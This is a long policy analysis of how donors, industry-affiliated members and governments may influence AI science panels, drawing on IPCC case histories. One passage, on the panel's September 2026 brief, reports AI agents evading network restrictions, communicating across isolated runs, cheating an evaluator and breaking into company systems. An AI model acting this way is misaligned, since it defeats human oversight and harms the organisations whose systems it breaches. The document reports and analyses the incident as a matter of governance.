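Suppose a panel's $4 million annual budget comes equally from four donors, and one of them leaves. The panel's income falls by 25%. If $2.4 million is committed to staff contracts for the year, the whole cut falls on the other $1.6 million, which pays for meetings, translation and briefs, and reduces it by 62.5%. To restore the budget, each remaining donor would have to give a third more.

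The effect shrinks quickly as the number of donors grows, again with 60% of the budget tied up in staff:

| Equal donors | Income lost if one leaves | Cut to meetings and briefs | Extra needed from each remaining donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |

If the donor who left had earmarked its money for the yearly in-person meeting, the panel would lose it. With pooled money, the members could keep the meeting and cut something else.

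The risk of losing a donor can affect a report before any donor leaves. For example, an official in the secretariat might hear that a donor government dislikes a draft passage on facial recognition by police. The official can ignore the complaint if the panel has 20 donors, but if it has only four, the official knows that next year's meeting may depend on that government. The official might then suggest milder wording without having been threatened, and the accounts would not show it.

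### Pools, caps and company money

Tucker and colleagues recommended pooled or ring-fenced money. Pooling stops a donor from choosing what the panel works on, while ring-fencing stops the panel's host from spending the money on something else. Donors can still withdraw under either arrangement, and a reserve would help more with that. In the example, $1 million in the bank would give the panel a year to find a replacement.

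A cap on each donor's share of funding would reduce the damage when one leaves, but it is hard for a young panel to meet. With a cap of 25%, a panel needs at least four donors, and if it has exactly four, they must all give the same amount. If three small donors give $600,000 between them, a fourth can give at most $200,000, even if it offered $2 million. For the UN Panel, a strict cap would mostly mean turning money away. The panel could instead accept a large gift and spread it over several years, which would also build up a reserve.

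The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a group of researchers who assess the evidence on online information and algorithms, has shown that a science panel can attract foundation money with few conditions. The Ford Foundation's grant record, *International Panel on the Information Environment*, lists $700,000 in general support for the three years to March 2027, which the IPIE can spend as it chooses. Ford published the amount and dates of its grant, but neither is available for the UN Panel's donors. The grant record doesn't establish whether the IPIE also refuses company money.

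The UN Panel could refuse money from AI companies without losing any current funding, since none is on its donor list. States encouraged companies to give in paragraph 11, but they did not oblige the Secretary-General to accept. Deciding which donors to exclude is harder. A ban on companies alone would still allow donations from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. A ban on anyone with a substantial financial interest in an AI developer would exclude the foundation, but it might also exclude foundations whose endowments hold technology shares. If that ban also applied to governments that invest in their own AI industries, it could rule out all three states that now pay for the panel.

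## Membership records: researchers from AI companies

Some members of the UN Panel are employees of AI companies, and refusing money from those companies would not keep their employees off the Panel. Anyone can count these members because the UN publishes each member's name with a short biography, but the total depends heavily on what counts as a company tie.

### Counting the UN Panel

Tony Oweke's figure of four of the 40 members covers people whose main job is at a large US technology company. On the UN's list, these are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel of Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Including Savarese requires a judgement about which job is his main one, since he is also a professor at Stanford.

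Small companies and companies outside the United States can also create conflicts of interest. Andrei Neznamov is a manager at Sberbank, Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Three more members have their main posts elsewhere but helped start AI businesses: Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI) and Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions). These six bring the total to a quarter of the panel.

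| Ties counted | Members added | Total | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main post at a large US technology company | Abebe Tadesse, Barral, Nickel, Savarese | 4 | 10% |
| Senior post at any other company | Dramé, Neznamov, Orús | 7 | 17.5% |
| Founder or partner of an AI business, with a main post elsewhere | Alhanai, Marivate, Sankowski | 10 | 25% |
| Founder of any other company, now or in the past | Ressa, Wang | 12 | 30% |
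| Business ties hinted at, with no company named | Rokach, Song, Teo | 15 | 37.5% |

The last two rows are borderline cases of a company tie, because Maria Ressa's company, Rappler, publishes news, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has run a Chinese research laboratory since 2023. The biographies of Lior Rokach, Haitao Song and Leslie Teo mention entrepreneurship, industry or board seats without further detail.

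The 10% figure is better for judging how much of a voice the largest companies have. The 25% figure is more useful for asking who might gain or lose money from the panel's conclusions, although it counts a founder of a small start-up the same as a research director at Meta. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, described members as independent of any company, and readers could easily conclude that none of them works for one.

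Counting company affiliations also misses people who build AI models outside companies. Teo leads SEA-LION, a large open language model, at AI Singapore, a national research programme. He would have a professional interest in what the panel writes about open models even if he sat on no boards.

### Counting the Safety Report

None of the 33 writers of the 2026 Safety Report had a post at an AI developer, according to the affiliations listed in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Fourteen were at universities, 12 at think tanks and specialist research groups, four at research institutes, and one at a British government research agency. The other two were independent. A broader definition of industry affiliation would include at least Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers. None of the 24 senior advisers had a company affiliation.

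Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as did about 30 organisations listed as civil society. One of those 30, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry, so industry supplied 19 of the roughly 48 reviewing organisations. The report also lists 71 informal reviewers without their affiliations, including James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.

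The UK government described a similar division of work for the 2025 edition, calling the writers "a diverse group of academics" and mentioning industry leaders only as reviewers. The word "academics" would fit the 2026 writers only loosely, because nearly half of them worked outside universities and research institutes.

Company reviewers could propose any change, but Bengio and the writers decided which to accept. OpenAI, for example, might have pointed out a misreported test result or argued that a passage on cyberattacks was too alarming. Unlike government advisers, companies can't have an unresolved disagreement recorded in a footnote.

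Readers can't see how the writers used this power, because the comments are unpublished. The acknowledgements also list companies rather than individuals, so Meta's comments could have come from a safety researcher or a lobbyist.

### What a count leaves out

A list of affiliations records where people work at one moment. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the Safety Report, appears under the University of Toronto, but he worked for Google until 2023. Another adviser, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Neither list includes shares or research grants, and a count of employers would leave out the ties to donors that Ahmed reported.

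A membership count also can't show how much anyone influenced the text. The four members from large US companies could have written a tenth of the UN Panel's first report, none of it, or only the passages about their employers' products.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the humans who develop and train the models. Companies might welcome that omission, but the panel could have arrived at it without any influence from its company members. Salvaggio described it as part of a drift in official definitions since 2019, including those of the OECD and the EU.

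### The case for company authors

Much of the expertise is inside companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models, and that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose ones. An engineer who has trained a model of that size might notice problems that a professor who has only read the published papers on safety testing could miss, such as two benchmark scores that came from tests with different settings, or a safeguard described in a company paper that would be easy to get around.

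Inside knowledge is a weaker reason to include company researchers on a panel than it seems, because a panel summarises published research. An employee's confidentiality agreement probably covers what only she knows, so she couldn't report an unpublished training failure. She could still explain what published results mean, but she could do much of that as a reviewer. The 2026 Safety Report covered model capabilities and technical safeguards in detail without a company author, which gives some support to this view. A record of errors that reviewers missed but an insider would have caught would be good evidence for including company researchers.

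Companies might also take findings more seriously if their own staff had worked on them. A safety team at Google DeepMind could mention Barral's role when asking managers for more time to test a model. But a company may be less eager to learn that its product is unsafe than Nebraska's farmers were to learn how much water they had left.

Excluding everyone with a company tie would affect some regions more than others. Excluding all ten people in the 25% count would remove three of the panel's eight African members, compared with seven of the other 32. In countries with few well-funded university laboratories, a good researcher may have to start a company or join a foreign one.

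The UN seems to have expected close contact with companies from the start. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, an official told reporters around the time of the nominations that there would be two-way engagement with private laboratories and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

### The case against

The obvious objection is money, especially since technology companies often pay researchers partly in shares.

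An employer's control over what its researchers publish may matter just as much. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. The paper came out in 2021.

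That dispute is old and is weak evidence of how Google treats its staff today. But Oweke noted in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the US companies with employees on the UN Panel have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research. Members have promised not to take instructions from anyone, but their employers have not promised to keep them on if they write something damaging. A researcher who worries about losing her job may leave out a sentence without anyone asking her to. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, although he added that Google had acted responsibly.

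Keeping company employees off a panel would solve only part of this problem. If a company stops its researchers from publishing a study, even a panel made up entirely of professors can't cite it.

Company authors can also reduce trust in a report, even if their work is fair. The British delegate told the General Assembly in February that trust in the panel's independence was essential to its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A reader who distrusts Meta may discount a chapter that its research director helped to write. The panel hasn't published who wrote each chapter, so that reader has reason to doubt all of them. Some people may also confuse the panel with the AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body convened by the UN. The chief executive of Salesforce co-chairs the commission, and its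 members include executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, as the American news site Common Dreams reported.

### Between author and outsider

A panel that excludes company employees from authorship, as the EU's does, can still draw on some of their knowledge by having them review drafts, as they do for the Safety Report. Reviewing gives them little power, but they comment after the writers have chosen the structure and most of the evidence, when a basic misunderstanding is harder to fix.

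An invited witness can help before drafting begins. For example, the panel could ask an OpenAI engineer how the company isolates its test systems, and publish the questions and answers. Observers are less useful, since they mostly listen. They might also tell their employers about an unwelcome finding before it is published, which would give the company time to prepare a response.

Recusal by topic keeps more expertise because the researcher remains a full author on other topics. Barral, who works on health care as well as AI research, could write about medical imaging and leave Google's models to other panel members. Recusal is harder for findings that concern every large developer, such as the UN Panel's central warning about safeguards.

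In the design by Morse and colleagues, people with industry ties could join working groups but not the main committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) included a faster route for reports on urgent subjects. A working group could approve and release a preliminary draft itself, then consult the main committee before the final version. Reporters would probably write about the draft, so keeping people with industry ties off the main committee would protect the panel's independence least when a subject was in the news.

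### The September 2026 brief

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a security incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief's web page lists the main sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research.

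This was a hard case for recusal because all four large US companies with employees on the panel had a stake in the subject. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of its largest investors. Google and Salesforce invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, so he was among the members best qualified to work on the brief and among those with the clearest conflict of interest.

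The public can't tell whether he or the other three took part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not name the drafters or mention any recusal on the web page or in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The release presents the findings as those of the whole panel of 40, which would include the four. It quotes only Bengio and Qinghua Lu, neither of whom works for a company. Kahl reported that the UN had agreed recusals with members where necessary, but did not say whether any applied to this brief.

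The panel's account of the incident is weak evidence against influence by OpenAI's competitors. A competitor would presumably have preferred a brief that blamed carelessness at OpenAI, since customers might then switch, to one that blamed training methods used across the industry, since governments might then regulate every developer. In its press release, the panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but called it a more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

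Some critics thought the brief was too kind to companies in general. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. They wanted more attention to legal liability. If they are right, the panel's focus on the model could benefit OpenAI and its rivals by shifting blame away from their managers.

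The criticism is partly fair, but by the critics' own account the panel discussed civil liability and attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Bengio has long had similar concerns about misaligned goals, so the emphasis on them may not be due to members from AI companies.

Who drafts a brief matters more than who drafts an annual report because, as Oweke pointed out, briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates on the same page. In the next version, the panel's members could state who drafted the brief and who stepped aside.

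## Case history: political pressure on the IPCC

A company with no employee on a science panel can still try to influence it by asking a government to act on its behalf. One such request involving the IPCC is well documented. In other episodes, a scandal led to new rules, the panel's largest donor left, and governments argued at length over when the next reports should come out.

### The replacement of Robert Watson

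On 6 February 2001, 17 days after George W. Bush became US president, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Its author asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist at the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC since 1996 and spoke openly about fossil fuels' role in global warming. According to Climate Files, an online document archive, the author also asked whether three American officials had lost their "positions of influence", recommended two well-known climate sceptics for appointments, and argued for delaying the IPCC's third assessment.

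The IPCC's member governments were due to elect a chair in April 2002. Lewis (2002) reported on the science news site SciDev.Net that only India had nominated a candidate by the March deadline, although the IPCC's staff expected to accept later nominations. The Bush administration then declined to renominate Watson. On 3 April the NRDC, an American environmental group, published the memo, which it had obtained under freedom of information law, with a press release titled *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). Two days later Brown (2002) wrote in The Guardian that the IPCC was about to hold its first contested election for chair.

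Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist who was already a vice-chair, won by 76 votes to 49 in Geneva on 19 April. The US delegate voted for him, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), and Britain voted for Watson, according to The Ecologist's *How ExxonMobil had an IPCC chairman fired*.

The Ecologist's headline claims more than the documents prove, which is that ExxonMobil sent the White House a request and that the US government later did what the memo's author wanted. White House officials told The New York Times that the memo did not affect their decisions about the panel. ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, that the company had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should be chair. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, during the fourteen months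 between the fax and the vote, and his officials had their own reasons to want a quieter chair. The memo's author also failed to get the delay, since the IPCC finished every part of the third assessment by September 2001.

CBS News reported a rival explanation after the vote, that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate for the first time and it was their turn. The American vote alone did not defeat Watson, who would still have lost by 75 to 50 with US backing. To win, he needed 14 of Pachauri's supporters to switch. But diplomats told The Guardian that the United States had campaigned behind the scenes among developing countries, according to an extract in All Our Yesterdays' *April 19, 2002* (2022). Pachauri said he had learned of American support only from the media.

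The two explanations are compatible. India supplied a candidate whom many countries were glad to support, and the US withdrew its backing from the incumbent and seems to have lobbied against him. Nobody has shown that this lobbying switched the 14 votes needed to change the result.

If replacing Watson with Pachauri was meant to produce a milder report, it failed. In 2001 the IPCC had judged it "likely" (a probability above 66%) that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Its fourth assessment, published under Pachauri in 2007, raised this to "very likely" (above 90%). The evidence had grown in the meantime, so the report might have been even stronger under Watson. Still, the outcome suggests that replacing the chair is a poor way to change the findings of a panel whose chapters have hundreds of authors.

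### The crisis of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails between climate scientists. In one, Phil Jones, an IPCC author, had promised to keep two papers he considered bad out of the next IPCC report. The report cited both papers anyway. An inquiry that the university commissioned found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised their lack of openness.

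Critics then found a real mistake in the 2007 assessment. Its volume on the impacts of climate change said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that glaciologists considered physically implausible. The date came from a report by WWF, a conservation charity, which had relied on a magazine interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not adequately address their comments. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

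At the same time, newspapers attacked Pachauri's outside interests. He ran an energy research institute in Delhi and advised banks and companies, some of which had money at stake in climate policy. Britain's Sunday Telegraph suggested that he was making a fortune from these ties. It apologised in August 2010, after the accountants KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally. The fees went to his institute, which still left him with an ordinary conflict of interest, and the IPCC had no policy for assessing it.

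Pachauri was himself under attack when he and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC dates the request to 10 March 2010 and the report to 30 August. The economist Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, said that the allegations in the press were beyond his remit, according to Global Warming is Real's *Recommendations are for managerial reform, not on climate science and assessment reports*. He added that many of the people his committee consulted were troubled by the lack of a conflict-of-interest policy.

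Environmental Protection's *IAC Recommends Basic Reform of IPCC Management Structure* (2010) lists the main proposals for the panel's leadership. Member governments acted on the review at four sessions between October 2010 and June 2012:

| What the review recommended | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Clearer handling of uncertainty and of sources without peer review | Began changes in 2010 |
| A conflict-of-interest policy for leaders, authors and staff | Adopted one in May 2011 |
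| An executive committee with three independent members | Created the committee without the independent members |
| One term for the chair and co-chairs | Accepted the limit, with room for exceptions |
| An executive director equal in rank to the senior scientists | Kept the existing post of secretary |
| A communications strategy | Adopted one in June 2012 |

Stephen McIntyre, a persistent critic of the IPCC, called the change to the executive committee sabotage in Climate Audit's *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011). The review's sponsors, however, said in the InterAcademy Council's *Statement by IAC* that they were pleased governments had adopted "so many" of the recommendations. Governments mostly carried out the reform, so "sabotage" is too strong. But McIntyre's criticism had some basis, because the proposals that governments weakened or dropped would have shifted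 power from the panel's existing leaders to outsiders and a stronger head of staff.

The crisis shows that a panel can benefit from adopting conflict-of-interest rules before it needs them. A policy in force in 2009 would have given Pachauri a way to declare his institute's income and others a way to judge it. It would not have prevented the glacier error, because that error came from careless sourcing and no one with a stake in the result seems to have asked for it.

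Pachauri kept his post until 2015. In 2013 the IPCC raised the probability that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950 to "extremely likely", or above 95%, so a year of hostile coverage had not made its authors more timid on that central question.

### The United States leaves

In February 2025, reports emerged that the US government had denied its officials permission to attend an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. NASA ended its staffing contract that month, but Kate Calvin, the NASA scientist who co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions, kept her IPCC role. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers follow the closed sessions, reported in *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* that she presented the group's progress report to governments in Bangkok that month.

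The State Department traditionally nominated American authors, but in 2025 the administration declined to do so, E&E News reported in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. American universities and scientific societies formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC and nominated researchers through the route open to observer organisations.

President Trump made the US withdrawal from the IPCC official on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum covered 66 bodies, and for those in the UN system, withdrawal meant ending participation or funding. The IPCC lost a donor that had given about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as the next largest donor. Its chair, the British energy researcher Jim Skea, said the remaining members would continue with the reports they had already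 agreed on, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*.

Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance's steering committee, still thought the American delegation's absence mattered, especially when governments negotiate the summaries, according to Rutgers University's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty*. Her worry is reasonable, since American diplomats used to help defend wording against other states. But a government that has left the panel also can't object to a sentence in a summary, so if the administration wanted softer reports, it gave up its most direct means of getting them.

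None of the main reports of the current cycle has come out yet, so nobody can compare them with earlier ones. In this episode, the IPCC's rules succeeded most clearly in letting American scientists stay involved through the observer route, though that could not replace the money or the staff.

### The fight over dates

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. It will consist of three working group reports, on physical science, impacts and cutting emissions, and a final report that draws them together. Governments agreed the dates within two years in each earlier cycle, according to a table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). This time they failed to agree at six consecutive sessions, from Istanbul in 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026.

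They disagree about the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, which ends at a UN summit in November 2028. Small island states, many of the poorest countries and most developed ones want all three reports in time for it. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. In Addis Ababa governments narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, set out for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries:

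| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report would be ready for the summit under every option, so the dispute is about the other two reports, especially the one on cutting emissions. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the last version of that report had helped the first stocktake by showing that action was relatively cheap. A country that sells oil might therefore prefer the next version to appear after the summit.

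Whatever their motives, the states that want more time have reasonable arguments. Kenya's representative said that researchers in developing countries need time to do and publish studies before the cut-off for new literature. Small ministries would also have to review several long drafts at once. The scientists who lead the working groups replied that the overlap was deliberate, so that reviewers could compare drafts. Saint Kitts and Nevis, itself a small developing state, said the faster schedule was not rushed, because this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last.

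Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate. The same delegation could be obstructing and also raising legitimate concerns. One test would be to offer the group that wants later dates extra money and staff for reviewers in poor countries in exchange for accepting the earlier dates. If it refused, the argument about inclusion would look like a pretext.

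Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a few states can block a timetable that most support, and the delay itself helps those who want later dates. Skea warned that the reports could meet the 2028 deadline only if governments settled the schedule by the end of 2026. Governments left Addis Ababa with neither a schedule nor a budget, and with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting called a "serious funding crisis".

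When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027, of $11.7 million according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. In its press release, the IPCC said the outcome allowed work on all planned reports to continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Judged by Skea's own deadline, the states that wanted later dates have probably got at least part of what they wanted without persuading the other governments.

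### People, money and dates

In the disputes of 2002, 2025 and 2026, governments pressured the IPCC over who led it or attended its meetings, who paid for it and when it would publish. They did not need to claim that a finding was false, which would have been harder because they would have had to persuade hundreds of authors. A government can vote for another candidate without giving a reason, and it can present a later deadline as fairness to poor countries.

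The events of 2009 and 2010 only partly fit this pattern. Critics attacked Pachauri, but they also attacked the panel's findings, and they were right about the glaciers. Most were journalists and bloggers, who had no vote or money to withhold and could harm the panel only by showing that it was wrong or untrustworthy.

Governments sometimes try to change what reports say, too. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on cutting emissions, though the full report kept the data. In Bangkok in March 2026, Saudi Arabia and India demanded that the IPCC delete an annex about a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly. Both countries objected to the science, and Saudi Arabia also objected to how the workshop came about. Skea replied that the annex was only a record of a meeting and that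 deleting it would reduce transparency. He moved to the next item without the usual formal acknowledgement of the report.

There may be more cases like these than the public record suggests, because governments discuss wording behind closed doors. Elections produce vote counts and missing budgets make news, so the known cases partly reflect what outsiders can see. In Bangkok, governments argued about the official record of past sessions. Germany and France wanted it to name the countries that took each position, and Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many speakers had supported a view.

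Governments can also change a report's findings without asking for changes to its text, by pressing for a different deadline. A later deadline brings a later cut-off for literature, which would let in newer studies and perhaps more from Africa and South Asia.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of these lessons apply directly to the AI panels. The UN Panel has even fewer known donors than the IPCC, so losing one could hurt it badly. Its open call for candidates lets scientists bypass a hostile government, as the observer route did for American scientists. The British government can replace the chair of the Safety Report without the vote of governments that was needed to replace the IPCC's chair.

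Unlike the IPCC, the UN Panel has no plenary of governments, and the General Assembly set its yearly deadline in the founding resolution, so a few states can't delay its report as they have delayed the IPCC's. But the lack of a plenary also leaves the Panel with weaker support. When the United States left the IPCC, more than 190 other governments still had a formal stake in its survival.

A faster schedule also changes the risks. Watson lost his post five years before the next assessment, so his successor had plenty of time. If the UN Panel lost a co-chair in April, it would still have to finish its report by July. Under the slowest option, the IPCC's report on cutting emissions would appear ten months later than under the first. That would be an irritation for climate policy, but an AI report delayed that long would describe systems that developers had since replaced. An annual panel can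 correct an error within a year, whereas the glacier date stood for almost three, but it may also make more errors, since the glacier date got through even the IPCC's long review.

The comparison is weakest on industry pressure. ExxonMobil could lobby the White House, but it couldn't stop anyone from measuring atmospheric temperature. Public agencies run most of the weather stations and satellites, so climate scientists depend far more on governments than on oil companies for their data. An AI panel relies much more on results that developers choose to share, and a company that disliked the panel's direction could withhold them. The public learned of the 2001 memo because it was sent to a government office subject to freedom of information law. A company's internal decision to keep a test result private would leave no record that the public could request under that law.

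## Case history: changes of government since 2024 and the AI assessments

The IPCC has continued through nearly four decades of elections in its member countries. International AI assessment began three years ago, and since then Britain has had three prime ministers and the United States has gone from supporting it to voting against it. France has had the same president throughout, which makes it a useful comparison.

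| What could change | United Kingdom | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | From "safety" to "security" in 2025, then towards global safety standards in 2026 | From support to rejecting "global governance" | From promoting industry in 2025 to warning about frontier risks in 2026 |
| Money | Rose after the 2024 election | None known beyond UN dues | None known beyond UN dues |
| People | Ran the Safety Report's secretariat, at least until February 2026 | Commented on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report | Nominated an adviser to the Safety Report |
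| Endorsement | Kept | Withdrew | Kept |

### Britain: new words, same secretariat

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government commissioned the Safety Report. Labour, under Keir Starmer, won the July 2024 election and continued the project. Officials awarded Mila its first contract that August, and the second was worth more than three times as much. The larger sum may only reflect a longer job, but the new government could have dropped the project at little expense before awarding either contract.

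British rhetoric changed more. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the leaders' declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported. The British government later explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Within days of the summit, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff kept running the secretariat, and the second edition of the Safety Report came out a year later.

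Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the science ministry, which had signed the Safety Report's contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan was the first AI minister to attend cabinet. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government and that experts were divided about the change.

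In September the new foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, Associated Press). This is hard to reconcile with Britain's refusal to sign in Paris 19 months earlier. Judging the Safety Report's prospects by ministers' language in early 2025 would have been too pessimistic. Their warmer language in 2026 could encourage too much optimism, since ministers have not said publicly who will produce the next edition.

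### The United States: from supporter to opponent

In November 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley declaration and announced its own AI safety institute. American diplomats then led the negotiations on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, which member states adopted by consensus in March 2024. A Commerce Department lawyer advised Bengio on the first full Safety Report.

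Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In June the administration renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But in August it let the UN Panel's founding resolution pass without a vote. A month later it opposed multilateral AI governance at a Security Council debate, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*.

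In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this and said American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. Their reasons are unknown. The government may have disliked the contents, or it may have been leaving international projects in general, as it had left the IPCC the month before. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked.

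The loss was mostly symbolic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, one fewer than the 30 that had seats in July 2025, which is consistent with a US withdrawal. "Backed" also overstates what the other countries did. According to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the backing comes from an advisory panel of nominees, and governments never approved the text line by line.

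Nine days after the report came out, the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with two abstentions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. States miss votes for many reasons, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the United States was than of how many governments care about the panel.

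### The American objections

Lauren Lovelace, the delegate, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record of the meeting. She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

This argument is weak when applied to the panel alone. Article 13 of the UN Charter tells the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social and other fields, and few UN activities fit that description better than a panel that summarises research. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. The US government sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, so it evidently thought then that the Assembly was competent to discuss the subject.

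The argument is stronger because the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI might lead to global rules. In paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly decided that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue would negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance, and the panel presents its yearly report at the same Dialogue. In the press release for its September brief, the panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which at the UN is the Security Council's responsibility. A government that opposes global rules on AI has a reason to object early, because later it would have to argue against both the rules and a body of UN-endorsed science.

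The main dispute is therefore whether states can accept an assessment without accepting rules. American practice on climate suggests they can. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the United States remained the IPCC's largest donor for another sixteen years. However, AI is worth more to the American economy than the Kyoto targets would have cost it, so the current administration may see less room for a similar compromise.

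Lovelace also said her government would not hand authority over AI to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel does have two Chinese members and a manager from a Russian state bank, but it has no authority over AI. An American refusal to take part also leaves other states more room to influence what happens next. Desmarais pointed out in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that American experts Vipin Kumar, who studies data mining, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist, kept their seats.

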